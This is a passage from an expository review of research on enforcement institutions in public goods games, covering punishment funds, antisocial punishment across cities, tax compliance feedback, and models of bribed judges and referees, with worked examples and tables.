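Funds that fined non-payers first also had more money left over. Ozono and colleagues point out that village headmen and kings could historically keep such a surplus. A ruler who can keep the surplus profits from punishing tax evasion even if the taxes don't increase cooperation.

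### Funds that survive although most people don't pay

In the models so far, people decide whether to contribute without knowing if a fund exists. In real life, people can usually see that there is a police force. *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) adds this visibility to the model of Sigmund and colleagues. Players first decide whether to pay for the fund, then everyone learns whether their group has one, and then they decide whether to contribute. If at least one player pays for the fund, every defector in the group is fined 1.5.

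This makes room for opportunists, who never pay for the fund and contribute only when there is one. Suppose a share *x* of a large population are opportunists and the rest pay. A payer always earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, because the fund makes everyone else contribute. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four members pays, and 0 otherwise. The two do equally well when

2 × (1 − *x*⁴) = 1.3

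which gives *x* ≈ 0.77. If there are more opportunists than this, too many groups lack a fund and paying becomes the better choice. If there are fewer, it is better to rely on others. The population therefore stays at about 77 percent opportunists and 23 percent payers, and 73 percent of groups have at least one payer and cooperate fully.

This fund doesn't need to fine non-payers, and it can arise even if everyone has to play the game. Opportunists behave like defectors when there is no fund, so their numbers can grow by chance in a population of defectors. Once they have spread, a single payer can turn a whole group into contributors.

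Fining non-payers would eliminate tax evasion here but leave average earnings at 1.3, because the extra fees use up the gain from more reliable cooperation. Earnings rise to 1.65 if the payers in a group split one fee of 0.7, and to 1.86 if the fund also fines non-payers.

The result depends on one payer being enough. If the fine grows with the number of payers, a stable mix exists only when punishment is cheap and effective enough. The fund also survives only if enough people know about it, about three-quarters of them in one set of simulations. Schoenmakers and colleagues found that everyone gains from publicity, since payers get more cooperation for their money and opportunists avoid fines.

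Concern for reputation can also lead people to pay for enforcement. In rural Japan, villagers hired "detectives" to stop one another from overusing communal forests. It was hard to see who took too much wood, but much easier to notice a detective who took bribes or imposed unfair fines. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to argue that people can solve a hard problem of cooperation by solving an easier one. In the paper's main example, supporting an institution takes a third as much sacrifice as honest dealing, and other people are three times as likely to see it. Leaving aside the institution's own effects, reputation can then motivate people to support the institution even if they are only about a ninth as patient as they would need to be to deal honestly. The institution turns their support into rewards, fines and monitoring that make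 honest dealing worthwhile for more people. This works only if support takes little sacrifice and is easy to see, and the gain is larger the more efficiently the institution uses what it receives.

### Starting a fund, and restarting one

Most enforcement bodies need more than one payer to start operating. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, studied a fund that needs a minimum number of payers, who share its cost once they reach that number. A population of payers is stable if each payer's share of the cost is less than the fine for not paying, and that share plus the contribution to the public good is less than the fine for defecting. A population of defectors is also stable, so the fund needs enough payers at the start.

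In one example, a fund in a very large group needs a fifth of the members to pay 1.5 each. Contributing to the public good costs 1, and the fund fines defectors 3 and contributors who don't pay into the fund 0.6. If everyone else defects, the fund succeeds once slightly more than a fifth of members pay. If everyone else contributes but doesn't pay, more than half must pay to bring each payer's share below the 0.6 fine. With fewer payers, the fund loses members until it closes, and defectors can return. A fund can therefore be harder to start among people who contribute but won't pay for enforcement than among defectors.

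Anagnou, Salge and Lewis (2025), in *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*, ask how a group ever reaches the required number when joining pays only after others have joined. They suggest that people may act as if the institution already existed. In their model of 20 people, contributing costs 1 and each monitor makes five checks. A free rider facing *m* monitors can expect to lose

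5 × *m* / 20

so it takes four monitors to make free riding as expensive as contributing. If people overestimate the expected loss by half, three monitors are enough. If they underestimate it by a quarter, it takes six.

Institutions also formed from a wider range of starting points when people disagreed about the risk, and the effect was stronger when their estimates varied more. Anagnou and colleagues modeled this disagreement by multiplying each person's expected loss by a random factor between a quarter and four, with equal chances of an overestimate or an underestimate. With one monitor, the true expected loss is 0.25. Someone who thinks it is four times as high expects to lose 1 and may as well contribute, while someone who thinks it is a quarter as high would have cheated even with an accurate estimate.

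Anagnou and colleagues call these errors unbiased because overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. The average estimate is still too high, because quadrupling a number changes it by more than quartering it does. Much of the benefit may therefore come from overestimating punishment rather than from disagreement itself. When they instead added or subtracted a random amount, the population moved unpredictably in both directions, and errors could bring down an institution as well as start one. It is also uncertain which errors people make, because experiments disagree on whether people exaggerate small probabilities or play them down. Anagnou and colleagues know of no experiment that tested this in a truly social setting.

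A fund that has opened can later fall below the number of payers it needs. *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño, 2026) models a tax authority whose budget is a fixed share of the tax it collects. Suppose the authority spends 5 percent of revenue on enforcement, catches evaders at a rate of 5 percent a year when everyone else pays, and fines them ten years' tax. If half the population stops paying, the budget and the detection rate both halve. With the model's standard values for imitation and for evaders who start paying unprompted, a society returns to full compliance if more than about 72 percent of people pay, but compliance falls to about 28 percent if fewer do.

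Under the same assumptions, spending just over 4.5 percent of revenue protects full compliance, but restoring it after a collapse takes about 5.4 percent. Returning to the old budget may therefore not bring taxpayers back. Meacci and colleagues found that heavier fines make both tasks cheaper, but that above a certain level they also create the tipping point. Deterrence by fines weakens as revenue falls, which gives people more reason to copy evaders. (A later section looks at taxes that fund a reputation body.)

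### Fining people who enforce

Fining people who fail to support enforcement can sustain a fund, but fining those who do the enforcing has the opposite effect in the model by Nguyen and colleagues. Their simulations placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each played against four neighbours. Some cooperators paid to punish defectors, and others paid to reward their neighbours. An outside institution could fine any of these types.

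When the institution fined peer punishers, alone or together with rewarders, cooperation fell almost to zero, below its level with no institution. Peer punishers and rewarders are cooperators themselves, so the fines removed cooperators as well as the pressure that had held defectors back. Once both types were gone, defectors outcompeted the plain cooperators who remained. Fining defectors was the only penalty that reliably helped, and even then, in a run with strong peer incentives, less than a third of the initial cooperation survived.

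These results are consistent with those on second-order punishment because the two kinds of fine fall on different people. A fund that fines non-payers makes supporting enforcement more profitable than leaving it to others, while a fine on peer punishers makes it less profitable. In the grid model, players copy neighbours according to differences in earnings, so an equal fine on plain cooperators and defectors would affect behaviour exactly as an equal reward for punishers and rewarders does. Nguyen and colleagues tested the reward but not the fine, and the reward raised cooperation more than any other reward policy.

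To impose such a fine, an institution would have to distinguish plain cooperators from peer punishers, which is impossible when nobody defects. A prepaid fund avoids this problem because the institution can check who has paid into it.

The fund in the model of Sigmund and colleagues fines peer punishers as well as defectors, because neither group has paid into it. Fining peer punishers does no harm there because the fund punishes defectors itself. On the grid, too, an institution that fined both groups kept cooperation higher than it was with no institution, though lower than when the institution fined only defectors. A state that suppresses vigilantes therefore has to catch the offenders they would have punished.

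## When punishment helps and when it harms

The models of funds and fines mostly assume that punishers target people who fail to contribute. In experiments, some players also punish people who contributed at least as much as they did, which researchers call antisocial punishment. This can leave a group poorer than if nobody had been able to punish.

A group can also lose by punishing free riders too often. In the version of the public goods game that most of the following experiments use, a player pays 1 token to take 3 from someone else, so each penalty point destroys 4 tokens. An extra token in the fund brings a group of four a gain of only 0.6. A penalty point therefore pays for itself only if it leads to at least

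4 / 0.6 ≈ 6.7

extra tokens of contributions, in that round or later ones. A threat that players rarely need to carry out can achieve this. Punishment that goes on round after round may not.

### The same game in 16 cities

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran this game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, including Boston, Zurich, Minsk, Muscat and Chengdu. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The players were anonymous, and nobody learned who had punished them.

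Contributions dwindled almost everywhere without punishment and held steady or rose with it. The levels with punishment still differed widely, as students in Athens contributed 29 percent of their tokens on average and students in Boston contributed 90 percent.

| City | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | Average contribution with punishment | Penalty points each member can assign per round before the group loses |
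|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 1.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 0.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | 1.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | 0 |

The last column, based on the costs above, is the rise in contributions multiplied by 0.6 and divided by 4. In Boston, the group gained overall if each member assigned fewer than 1.3 points a round. In the bottom three cities, contributions didn't rise, so every point left the group worse off. Punishment reliably increased contributions in 11 of the 16 cities.

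Antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who gave as much as the punisher or more, varied greatly from city to city, while punishment of free riders varied little. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in some other cities people punished those who had given as much or more just as harshly as those who had given less. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

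Antisocial punishment also weakened the effect of punishing free riders. In cities where it was common, low contributors raised their contributions less after losing tokens to punishment. Herrmann and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people gain little by contributing more if they expect to be punished for that too. A player who expects to lose 3 tokens whatever they do is still 0.6 tokens better off for each token they don't contribute.

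To explain the differences, the researchers used two measures of the countries where the students lived. One came from surveys asking whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are ever justified, and the other rated the quality of courts, police and contract enforcement. Antisocial punishment was harsher where people tolerated such cheating more and where the rule of law was weaker. Students from countries with stricter civic norms also punished free riders more, but the rule of law made no clear difference to how much students punished free riders.

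These results suggest that neighbours' disapproval cannot replace missing courts. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal punishment works best where formal enforcement already works well. But antisocial punishment also correlated with several other traits of a country, such as how individualistic its culture is, and 16 cities are too few to tell which trait matters.

### Revenge or conformity

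Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was a likely motive for punishing high contributors. A free rider who loses tokens can't see who took them, but may suspect the high contributors and punish them in the next round. In the pooled data from all the cities, players who had lost more to punishment in one round punished high contributors more in the next.

*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021), a reanalysis from the University of Haifa, casts doubt on revenge as a general explanation for antisocial punishment, the punishing of high contributors. Of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, only Samara and Seoul had a statistically reliable link between losing tokens and punishing high contributors afterwards. The link was also reliable in five cities where antisocial punishment was rare, including Boston and Zurich. Revenge therefore seems to explain antisocial punishment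 best in cities where such punishment is rare.

The same paper reports a new experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Some stayed in one group for six rounds, while others never met the same person twice. High contributors received about as much punishment in both conditions, and the amount didn't depend on how much the punisher had lost in the round before. If revenge were the motive, they should have been punished less among strangers, because whoever had taken the punisher's tokens had moved to another group.

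The researchers then sorted players in every city by whom they punished. In Boston, 45 percent contributed and punished only people who gave less than they did, while 10 percent punished both those who gave less and those who gave more. In Athens, the figures were 10 percent and 55 percent. In most cities, few people punished only high contributors. Those who punished both groups typically gave about half their tokens and spent about as much on punishing free riders as on punishing generous players. The researchers call them "norm-keepers" and suggest that they enforce a norm of mediocrity.

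Players who punish any departure from the usual amount can keep a group's contributions as stable at 6 tokens as at 18. This would explain why contributions became stable in all 16 cities but at such different levels.

A city's contributions correlated at 0.86 with the share of its punishers who punished only free riders. Some of this correlation is built into the measure. Where nearly everyone contributes all 20 tokens, hardly anyone contributes more than the punisher, so a player who would punish any deviation looks like one who punishes only free riders.

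### The same kind of players under different rules

Herrmann and colleagues kept the game the same and changed the players. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) instead varied the game in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people from two online platforms and varied 14 features, including group size, the number of rounds, whether players could chat and whether they could reward one another. Their 360 conditions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. *Science* published the study in April 2026.

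Alsobay and colleagues measured welfare on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. The four players in the earlier example earn 80 tokens together in the first case and 128 in the second, so a total of 104 would score 0.5. Punishment counts against the score because it destroys tokens.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
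|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens contributed | 73% | 80% |
| Average welfare score | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Welfare score where punishment helped most | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Welfare score where punishment did most harm | 0.78 | 0.44 |

With punishment, people contributed more but ended up worse off on average. If punishment had not lowered scores, contributions of 80 percent would have given a score of about 0.80, so punishment used up roughly a fifth of the groups' gains from cooperating. Its effect ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss.

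These extremes come from groups of similar conditions, each of which the researchers ran only once. They then chose 20 new pairs of conditions at random and ran each 8 to 12 times. The largest loss was again 44 percent, but the largest gain was only 29 percent. Average welfare also fell by less than before, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Serious harm therefore seems better established than the largest benefits.

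A statistical model trained on the first set of games predicted about half of the variation in the new ones. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions. Both groups' average forecasts did little better than guessing the average result every time, and no individual beat the model.

The best predictor was whether players could communicate. Punishment was more beneficial when they could. When the researchers scrambled this information, the model's errors grew by 60 percent, more than three times the increase for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more useful only if players could talk. The next most important feature was whether the tokens started in the players' own accounts or in the shared fund. Starting them in the fund helped when players could withdraw any amount, but hurt when they had to take all or nothing.

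The amount of damage a punisher could do per token hardly affected the predictions. This is surprising because in many models that ratio determines whether enforcement is worthwhile. Alsobay and colleagues think the setting may matter more than the strength of the penalties, but they allow that their model may have missed a real pattern.

### Society and rules together

Alsobay and colleagues show that people from much the same population can gain or lose a great deal from punishment, depending on the rules. They didn't compare societies, so their results can't show that norms are unimportant. The rules may also work partly through norms. Players who can chat can agree on how much to give and whom to punish, while strangers who can't chat have to guess. Alsobay and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

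*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) combined 83 studies from 18 countries. On average, punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations, or 0.57 after a correction for weak results that may have gone unpublished. Punishment worked better in countries where more people say that most others can be trusted.

Trust alone explained 11 percent of the variation in results. Adding three features of the game (the number of rounds, the size of the group and whether its members stayed together) raised this to 38 percent, even though all the studies followed the same basic procedure. Civic norms explained little more once trust, national wealth and democracy were accounted for.

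Some countries don't fit the pattern. Turkey had the strictest civic norms in the sample, but punishment had little effect there. Punishment didn't help at all in Saudi Arabia, where the trust score was about 80 percent higher than in the United States. The analysis also isn't independent of the 16-city experiment, which supplied the only data for ten of the 18 countries.

Switzerland and Russia are more informative, because researchers ran both short and long games in each. The table gives the effect of punishment on contributions, in standard deviations, from the studies that Balliet and Van Lange collected.

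| | One round, groups of three | Ten rounds, same group of four throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.30 to 0.31 | 1.21 to 1.87 |
| Russia | −0.17 to 0.18 | 0.39 |

Punishment worked better in the longer game in both countries. It worked better in Switzerland in both games, and by a wider margin in the longer one. Changing the rules can therefore help much more in one society than in another.

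Societies may differ more in what people expect of one another than in what they are willing to do. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, studied 360 students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Each student played one round without punishment and one with it, in different groups, so no one could take revenge in a later round.

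In all four countries, most students were conditional cooperators, people who give more when others do. Punishment of free riders was about as common in Britain and the United States as in Morocco and Turkey, and antisocial punishment was slightly rarer in the latter two. Even so, the option to punish raised average contributions from 7.1 to 8.1 tokens in the United States and from 7.9 to 10.4 in Britain, but produced no reliable change in Morocco or Turkey.

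American and British students expected higher contributions from others and more punishment for free riding, but they overestimated the amount of punishment. The threat of punishment seems to have worked where people believed in it, even though actual punishment was much the same everywhere.

This explanation has gaps. In the game without punishment, Turkish students were no more pessimistic about others than American or British ones. And Istanbul was one of the cities with a lot of antisocial punishment in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment. Weber and colleagues also cite experiments in Russia where people punished high contributors in a single-round game, so such punishment may not need repeated rounds to develop.

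Expectations also matter outside universities. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a two-player experiment with 101,123 people, chosen to represent the populations of 125 countries. About two-thirds cooperated. Their choices depended on whether they expected others to cooperate, what they thought people ought to do, and their own preferences. The weight of each factor varied between countries.

### Whether norms or enforcement come first

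Enforcement may work because good norms already exist, or it may create those norms. *Conditional punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2020) provides direct evidence that norms influence people's willingness to punish. The study paired 999 people in a game where each could cooperate or defect and then punish a partner who had defected. Some participants could make their punishment depend on how many people in an earlier group had cooperated, and others on how severely that group had punished. The earlier group had no effect on anyone's earnings.

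Many participants either never punished or punished regardless of what the earlier group had done. Others followed its example closely. One type of participant assigned an average of 1.6 penalty points when fewer than 5 percent of the earlier group had cooperated, and 6.3 when more than 95 percent had. Another assigned 0.8 points when the earlier group hadn't punished at all, and 6.5 when it had punished as much as possible.

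Li and colleagues modelled how such people interact. Suppose 30 percent of a population always punish defectors, 20 percent never do, and 50 percent punish only if they think most others cooperate or punish. Everyone cooperates if they expect more than half the population to punish. If people start out optimistic, 80 percent are ready to punish and everyone cooperates, but if they start out pessimistic, only 30 percent punish and everyone defects. The same population can remain in either state because people's behaviour confirms their expectations.

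Occasional mistakes can tip the population from one state into the other. In the model, if mistakes are very rare, cooperation prevails in the long run when

share who always punish + ½ × share who punish conditionally > ½

The example gives 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, which is just enough. But the model produces long stable periods between sudden shifts, so a population that would eventually cooperate may defect for a long time first.

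Balliet and Van Lange think that trust and enforcement strengthen each other. If so, comparing countries can't show which came first. In the 16-city experiment, students in the cities that later had the most antisocial punishment already contributed less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had lost tokens. They must have brought their expectations to the experiment, but they may have learned them from living with weak courts.

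Cause and effect are also hard to separate in research on honesty. Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz compared 23 countries in 2016 and, as Weber and colleagues note, found that honesty differs between societies. People may become dishonest where others break rules and get away with it, but widespread dishonesty also makes rules harder to enforce.

Communities within one region are easier to compare because they share more of their history. Rustagi, in *The Interdependence of Rules and Civic Values in Commons Management*, studied 51 groups of Arsi Oromo people in Ethiopia that shared a religion and a kind of organisation. A government programme had given each group the right to manage a block of forest. The main threat to the forest was livestock eating the young trees, and 46 percent of the groups had bylaws that restricted grazing. Rustagi used a version of the public goods game to measure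 how many members were conditional cooperators.

Groups with both bylaws and conditional cooperators had about 25 to 29 more young trees per hectare, where the average was 67. Neither made a measurable difference alone. Conditional cooperators in groups with bylaws spent twice as much time patrolling the forest as those in groups without bylaws, and they expected others to contribute more. The bylaws appear to have given cooperators confidence in their neighbours, which led them to help with enforcement.

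Groups whose members already trusted one another may still have been more likely to write bylaws. Rustagi found no sign that these groups had started with better forests. The difference appeared in young broadleaf trees, which livestock eat, but not in conifers or mature trees. These checks make it likely that the groups controlled grazing better, but they can't show whether the bylaws created the trust.

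### Copying an enforcement body into another society

A government that copies the powers and procedures of a foreign tax court or anti-corruption agency can't also copy the expectations that help the original work. Rustagi's results suggest that rules may achieve little without people willing to enforce them. An agency with paid inspectors depends less on volunteers than a village forest does, but it still needs people to act as witnesses, file complaints and pay taxes.

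Giving group members the power to punish one another is risky where many people punish those who contribute more than their share. Herrmann and colleagues saw this as a reason for modern states to keep the power to punish for themselves. Written rules can forbid a central body to fine anyone for contributing too much, just as the funds in the laboratory experiments fined only people who had failed to pay something.

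Real officials have more discretion than laboratory software, and they come from the same society as everyone else. Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015), in *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups*, let leaders of the Ethiopian forest groups punish members in an experiment. Some leaders used this power to promote equality and efficiency, and their groups' forests did relatively well. Others punished indiscriminately, and their forests did relatively badly. Concentrating the power to punish in one person therefore doesn't prevent antisocial punishment, and it makes the choice of that person more important. (The next section turns to officials who take bribes.)

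The Haifa paper instead recommends that group members first agree on the least and the most that anyone should contribute. They may then need little punishment and no central authority. Communication helped in the study by Alsobay and colleagues, which fits this advice, but the players were chatting about tokens and had no long-standing grievances to settle.

A new enforcement body might also change what people expect of each other. In the model by Li and colleagues, a population can move from defection to cooperation once people believe more than half of the others will punish. Visible, consistent enforcement in the first months could help create that belief, and an early scandal could destroy it. A copied institution may therefore fail in a society where it could have lasted if people had trusted it from the start.

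Nobody can yet predict from experiments with students and online volunteers how a new enforcement body will turn out. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of Alsobay's co-authors, warned in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that there is "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings". He advised policymakers to run experiments in the setting they care about. A government could introduce the body in randomly chosen districts first and survey people's expectations in all districts. Comparing the districts would show whether the body works there and whether enforcement can change norms, a question that comparisons between countries can't settle.

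## Bribed enforcers and the audits that deter bribery

Whoever decides which members to fine or disgrace can sell that decision, as the four players' watchman could for 10 tokens. An official who cares only about money will refuse a bribe only if taking it might cost more than it brings in. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) calculates when bribes meet that condition for an institution whose only power is to announce who has a good reputation.

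### Why people need a public judge

In the model, every member of a large population can help every other. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, *b*. Discriminators help only people with a good reputation, and defectors help nobody. Members tend to copy whoever has a higher payoff.

Reputations follow a norm called Stern Judging. A donor gets a good reputation by helping a good person or refusing to help a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Members therefore punish wrongdoers by withholding help, which takes no sacrifice and earns them a good reputation.

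The norm fails if people judge one another privately. Suppose Ana helps Ben because she thinks well of him. An observer who thinks badly of Ben will now think badly of Ana too. People see different events and make different mistakes, so such disagreements multiply until half the population approves of any given person and half disapproves, whatever that person does. Discriminators then earn (*b* − *c*)/2 on average and defectors earn *b*/2, so defection spreads until nobody helps and everyone earns 0.

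When a single judge announces everyone's reputation, members no longer disagree about who has a good one. Let *u* be the chance that the judge gets a verdict wrong. In a group of discriminators, each discriminator has a good reputation with probability 1 − *u*, and a lone defector has one with probability 2*u*(1 − *u*). If *u* is 0.05, these probabilities are 95 percent and 9.5 percent, and defectors cannot spread as long as the recipient of help gains at least 1.11 times what the helper gives up.

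The judge needs no police because the members punish offenders themselves. Kessinger and Plotkin compare this arrangement to the International Criminal Court, which relies on member states to carry out its arrest warrants, and to the medieval Church's use of excommunication.

### What members will pay for the judge

Members earn nothing without the judge and (*b* − *c*)(1 − *u*) with one. That difference is the most they would rationally pay:

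*T* = (*b* − *c*) × (1 − *u*)

If *b* is 5, *c* is 1 and *u* is 0.05, *T* is 3.8. A tax of *T* would leave members no better off than if they had no judge, so suppose each member pays only a share *r* of *T*. With *N* members, the judge's salary is *N* × *r* × *T*.

Each member would still prefer that others pay the tax. The institution therefore checks payments, catches an evader with probability *d*, and announces that the evader has a bad reputation. The strategy of cooperating but evading the tax cannot spread if *d* is greater than the tax share, *r*. If the tax share is 0.2, catching slightly more than one evader in five is enough.

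Defectors who also evade the tax cannot spread if

*b*/*c* > 1 + 2*u*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *r* − 2*u*(1 − *d*))

This applies when 1 − *r* is greater than 2*u*(1 − *d*). Otherwise, evading defectors can spread no matter how valuable cooperation is. The condition is usually easy to meet. With an error rate of 0.05, a tax share of 0.2 and a 30 percent chance of catching evaders, *b*/*c* needs to be only about 1.10. Lower taxes always make these evaders easier to resist, because the people who pay keep more of their money.

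### The smallest bribe a judge will accept

Suppose an audit exposes a corrupt judge with probability *β*. The judge then loses the salary, *s*, but keeps the bribe, *B*. Taking the bribe brings in *B* + (1 − *β*)*s* on average, and refusing it brings in *s*. The judge therefore accepts any bribe above

*B* = *β* × *s*

A judge with a salary of 760 and a 1 in 500 chance of exposure will accept any bribe above 1.52, the salary multiplied by the chance of exposure. This threshold comes from solving Becker and Stigler's rule for the bribe instead of the official's reward.

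Kessinger and Plotkin count only the current round's salary as the judge's loss from dismissal, but if dismissal is permanent, the judge also loses all future pay. A judge who values next round's pay at 0.9 of this round's has ten times as much to lose, like the three guards in the earlier example, and would demand ten times the bribe. The threat of confiscation makes little difference if audits are rare, because the judge will probably keep the bribe.

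### Why a poorly funded judge is cheap to bribe

The salary is *N* × *r* × *T*, so the smallest bribe is *Nβ* times the tax each honest member pays. If *Nβ* is below 1, cooperation can't last, because bribing the judge costs less than paying the tax and also guarantees a good reputation.

An unconditional briber never helps anyone, never pays the tax, and bribes the judge every round. Everyone helps the briber, who earns *b* minus the bribe. Taxpayers can keep such bribers from spreading if

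*b*/*c* > 1 + 1 / ((1 − *u*) × [1 + (*Nβ* − 1) × *r*] − 1)

where

- *b* is the benefit of receiving help and *c* the cost of giving it;
- *u* is the judge's error rate;
- *N* is the number of members;
- *β* is the chance that an audit exposes a corrupt judge in a given round;
- *r* is the tax as a share of the most that members would pay.

If (1 − *u*) × [1 + (*Nβ* − 1) × *r*] is 1 or less, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough.

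This example uses an error rate of 0.05 and an *Nβ* of 2, which could represent 1,000 members and a 1 in 500 chance of exposure. The earnings in the table again assume that *b* is 5 and *c* is 1.

| Tax share *r* | Tax per member | Smallest bribe | Taxpayer earns | Briber earns | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 3.61 | 4.62 | No ratio is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 3.48 | 8.1 |
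| 0.4 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 2.28 | 1.96 | 4.0 |

At a tax share of 0.05, the judge earns so little that a bribe of 0.38 buys a perfect reputation. Raising the share to 0.4 costs each taxpayer 1.33 more but raises the necessary bribe by 2.66, so bribers earn less than taxpayers. Members who cut the judge's budget to save money can therefore make bribery profitable.

More frequent audits can replace higher pay. If *Nβ* rises from 2 to 9, a tax share of 0.05 protects cooperation as well as a share of 0.4 did before, and taxpayers keep 3.61 instead of 2.28. Audits are free in this model, but if they cost money, members would have to weigh that cost against the cost of a higher salary.

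In the model, the judge also receives all the tax revenue. At a tax share of 0.2, the judge's salary is 760, or 250 times what a taxpayer keeps. The bribe needed to corrupt the judge rises with the population because more people pay that salary while each briber pays alone. A real institution spends much of its budget on offices and investigations, which its officials don't lose if they are caught taking bribes.

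Dividing the salary among several judges doesn't make bribery more expensive. Each judge accepts a smaller bribe, so bribing them all costs the same as bribing one judge who earns the whole salary. The total may be lower, because the briber needs to pay only enough judges to get the required number of favourable verdicts.

Kessinger and Plotkin found that communities with reliable gossip would pay less for a central judge, because they already cooperate among themselves. The judge of a society of such communities would earn less and be easier to bribe.

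### Bribers who wait until they are caught

A conditional briber evades the tax and bribes the judge only after detection. If the institution catches one evader in ten, the briber rarely pays anything. With *Nβ* still at 2, doubling the tax share from 0.2 to 0.4 costs a taxpayer 0.76 a round but raises the briber's average payment by only 0.15, so the taxpayer's lead over the briber shrinks from 2.26 to 1.66.

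Higher taxes thus protect cooperation against unconditional bribers but can weaken it against conditional ones, depending on the chance of detecting an evader. They cost the conditional briber more than the taxpayer if *d* × *Nβ* is above 1, and less if it is below 1. In the example, the institution must catch more than half of all evaders before a tax increase helps against conditional bribers.

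Catching more evaders can also backfire while bribes are cheap. At a tax share of 0.2, a detected evader pays 1.52 for a good reputation that brings in 5. A defector who escapes detection has only a 9.5 percent chance of a good reputation. The conditional briber is therefore better off being detected, and the extra checks lead more people to bribe the corrupt judge.

### Referees who copy one another

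The smallest bribe each person must pay falls if many people bribe the same judge. If ten people bribe a judge in one round, each can pay a tenth as much, because exposure still costs the judge only one salary. Kessinger and Plotkin ask whether taxpayers can keep bribery from spreading while it is rare, so their condition doesn't show whether taxpayers could drive out bribery that is already common.

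In *Supervised cooperation on interdependent public goods games*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated a population in which corruption is common from the start. They placed 2,500 players on a grid and gave each a referee to oversee that player and four neighbours. Fair referees receive a fixed fee and fine defectors a share of their earnings. Corrupt referees give up the fee and take a bribe from every defector in the group. Both players and referees tend to copy better-paid neighbours.

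Suppose the fee is 0.5 and each bribe is 0.2. A corrupt referee with three defectors in the group collects 0.6 and earns more than a fair one. With two defectors, the corrupt referee collects only 0.4 and earns less. Fair referees therefore spread where cooperators are common, and cooperators do better where referees are fair. In the simulations, defectors and corrupt referees spread first, but surviving clusters of cooperators and fair referees later grew in matching places on the two grids.

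Fees matter here as salaries do in the tax model. In one setting where bribes were only 0.1 and defectors filled the population, all referees became corrupt at a fee of 0.3 and fair at a fee of 0.7.

Large bribes also hurt defectors by lowering their earnings, much as a fine does, although the money goes to the referee. Without referees, cooperators survive on this grid only if the fund multiplies contributions by more than about 3.74. The threshold falls to 2.7 with bribes of 0.2 and to 2.2 with bribes of 0.4.

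In this model, referees are assumed never to demand money from cooperators, and corrupt referees are assumed to lose their fee automatically, as if an auditor caught them every time. Both assumptions make corruption less harmful than it might be in other settings.

### Powerful leaders and transparency

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes bribery as small-scale cooperation that undermines cooperation on a larger scale. The official and the briber help each other at everyone else's expense. Muthukrishna and three colleagues tested the effects of bribery in a 2017 experiment with 274 people in Canada.

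Participants played in groups of four to seven, and each received 10 points a round to keep or contribute to a shared fund. Each round, a randomly chosen player acted as leader and could use tax money to fine the others. In some games, players could also offer the leader points. The leader could then accept a player's offer, fine that player or do nothing.

Average contributions were 25 percent lower when bribery was possible, a drop of 1.4 points a round. Muthukrishna and colleagues also varied the leader's power. A weak leader's fine took 1 point from a player for each tax point spent, and a strong leader's took 3. Strong leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe as weak leaders.

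When the shared fund paid little, stronger leaders raised contributions if nobody could bribe them and lowered them if people could. The leader's own earnings help explain this. In a group of seven where each contributed point pays every player 0.3, the leader gains 1.8 points if the other six each contribute one more point, but 6 if they pay the leader those points as bribes instead.

The researchers then tried two kinds of transparency. Under partial transparency, players saw how much the leader had contributed. Under full transparency, they also saw every contribution and bribe, without names, and how the leader had responded. The table shows changes in contributions in standard deviations, each about 3.3 points in this experiment.

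| Leader | Return to each player per point contributed | Effect of allowing bribery | Effect of adding partial transparency | Effect of adding full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Strong | 0.3 | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| Weak | 0.6 | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Strong | 0.6 | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

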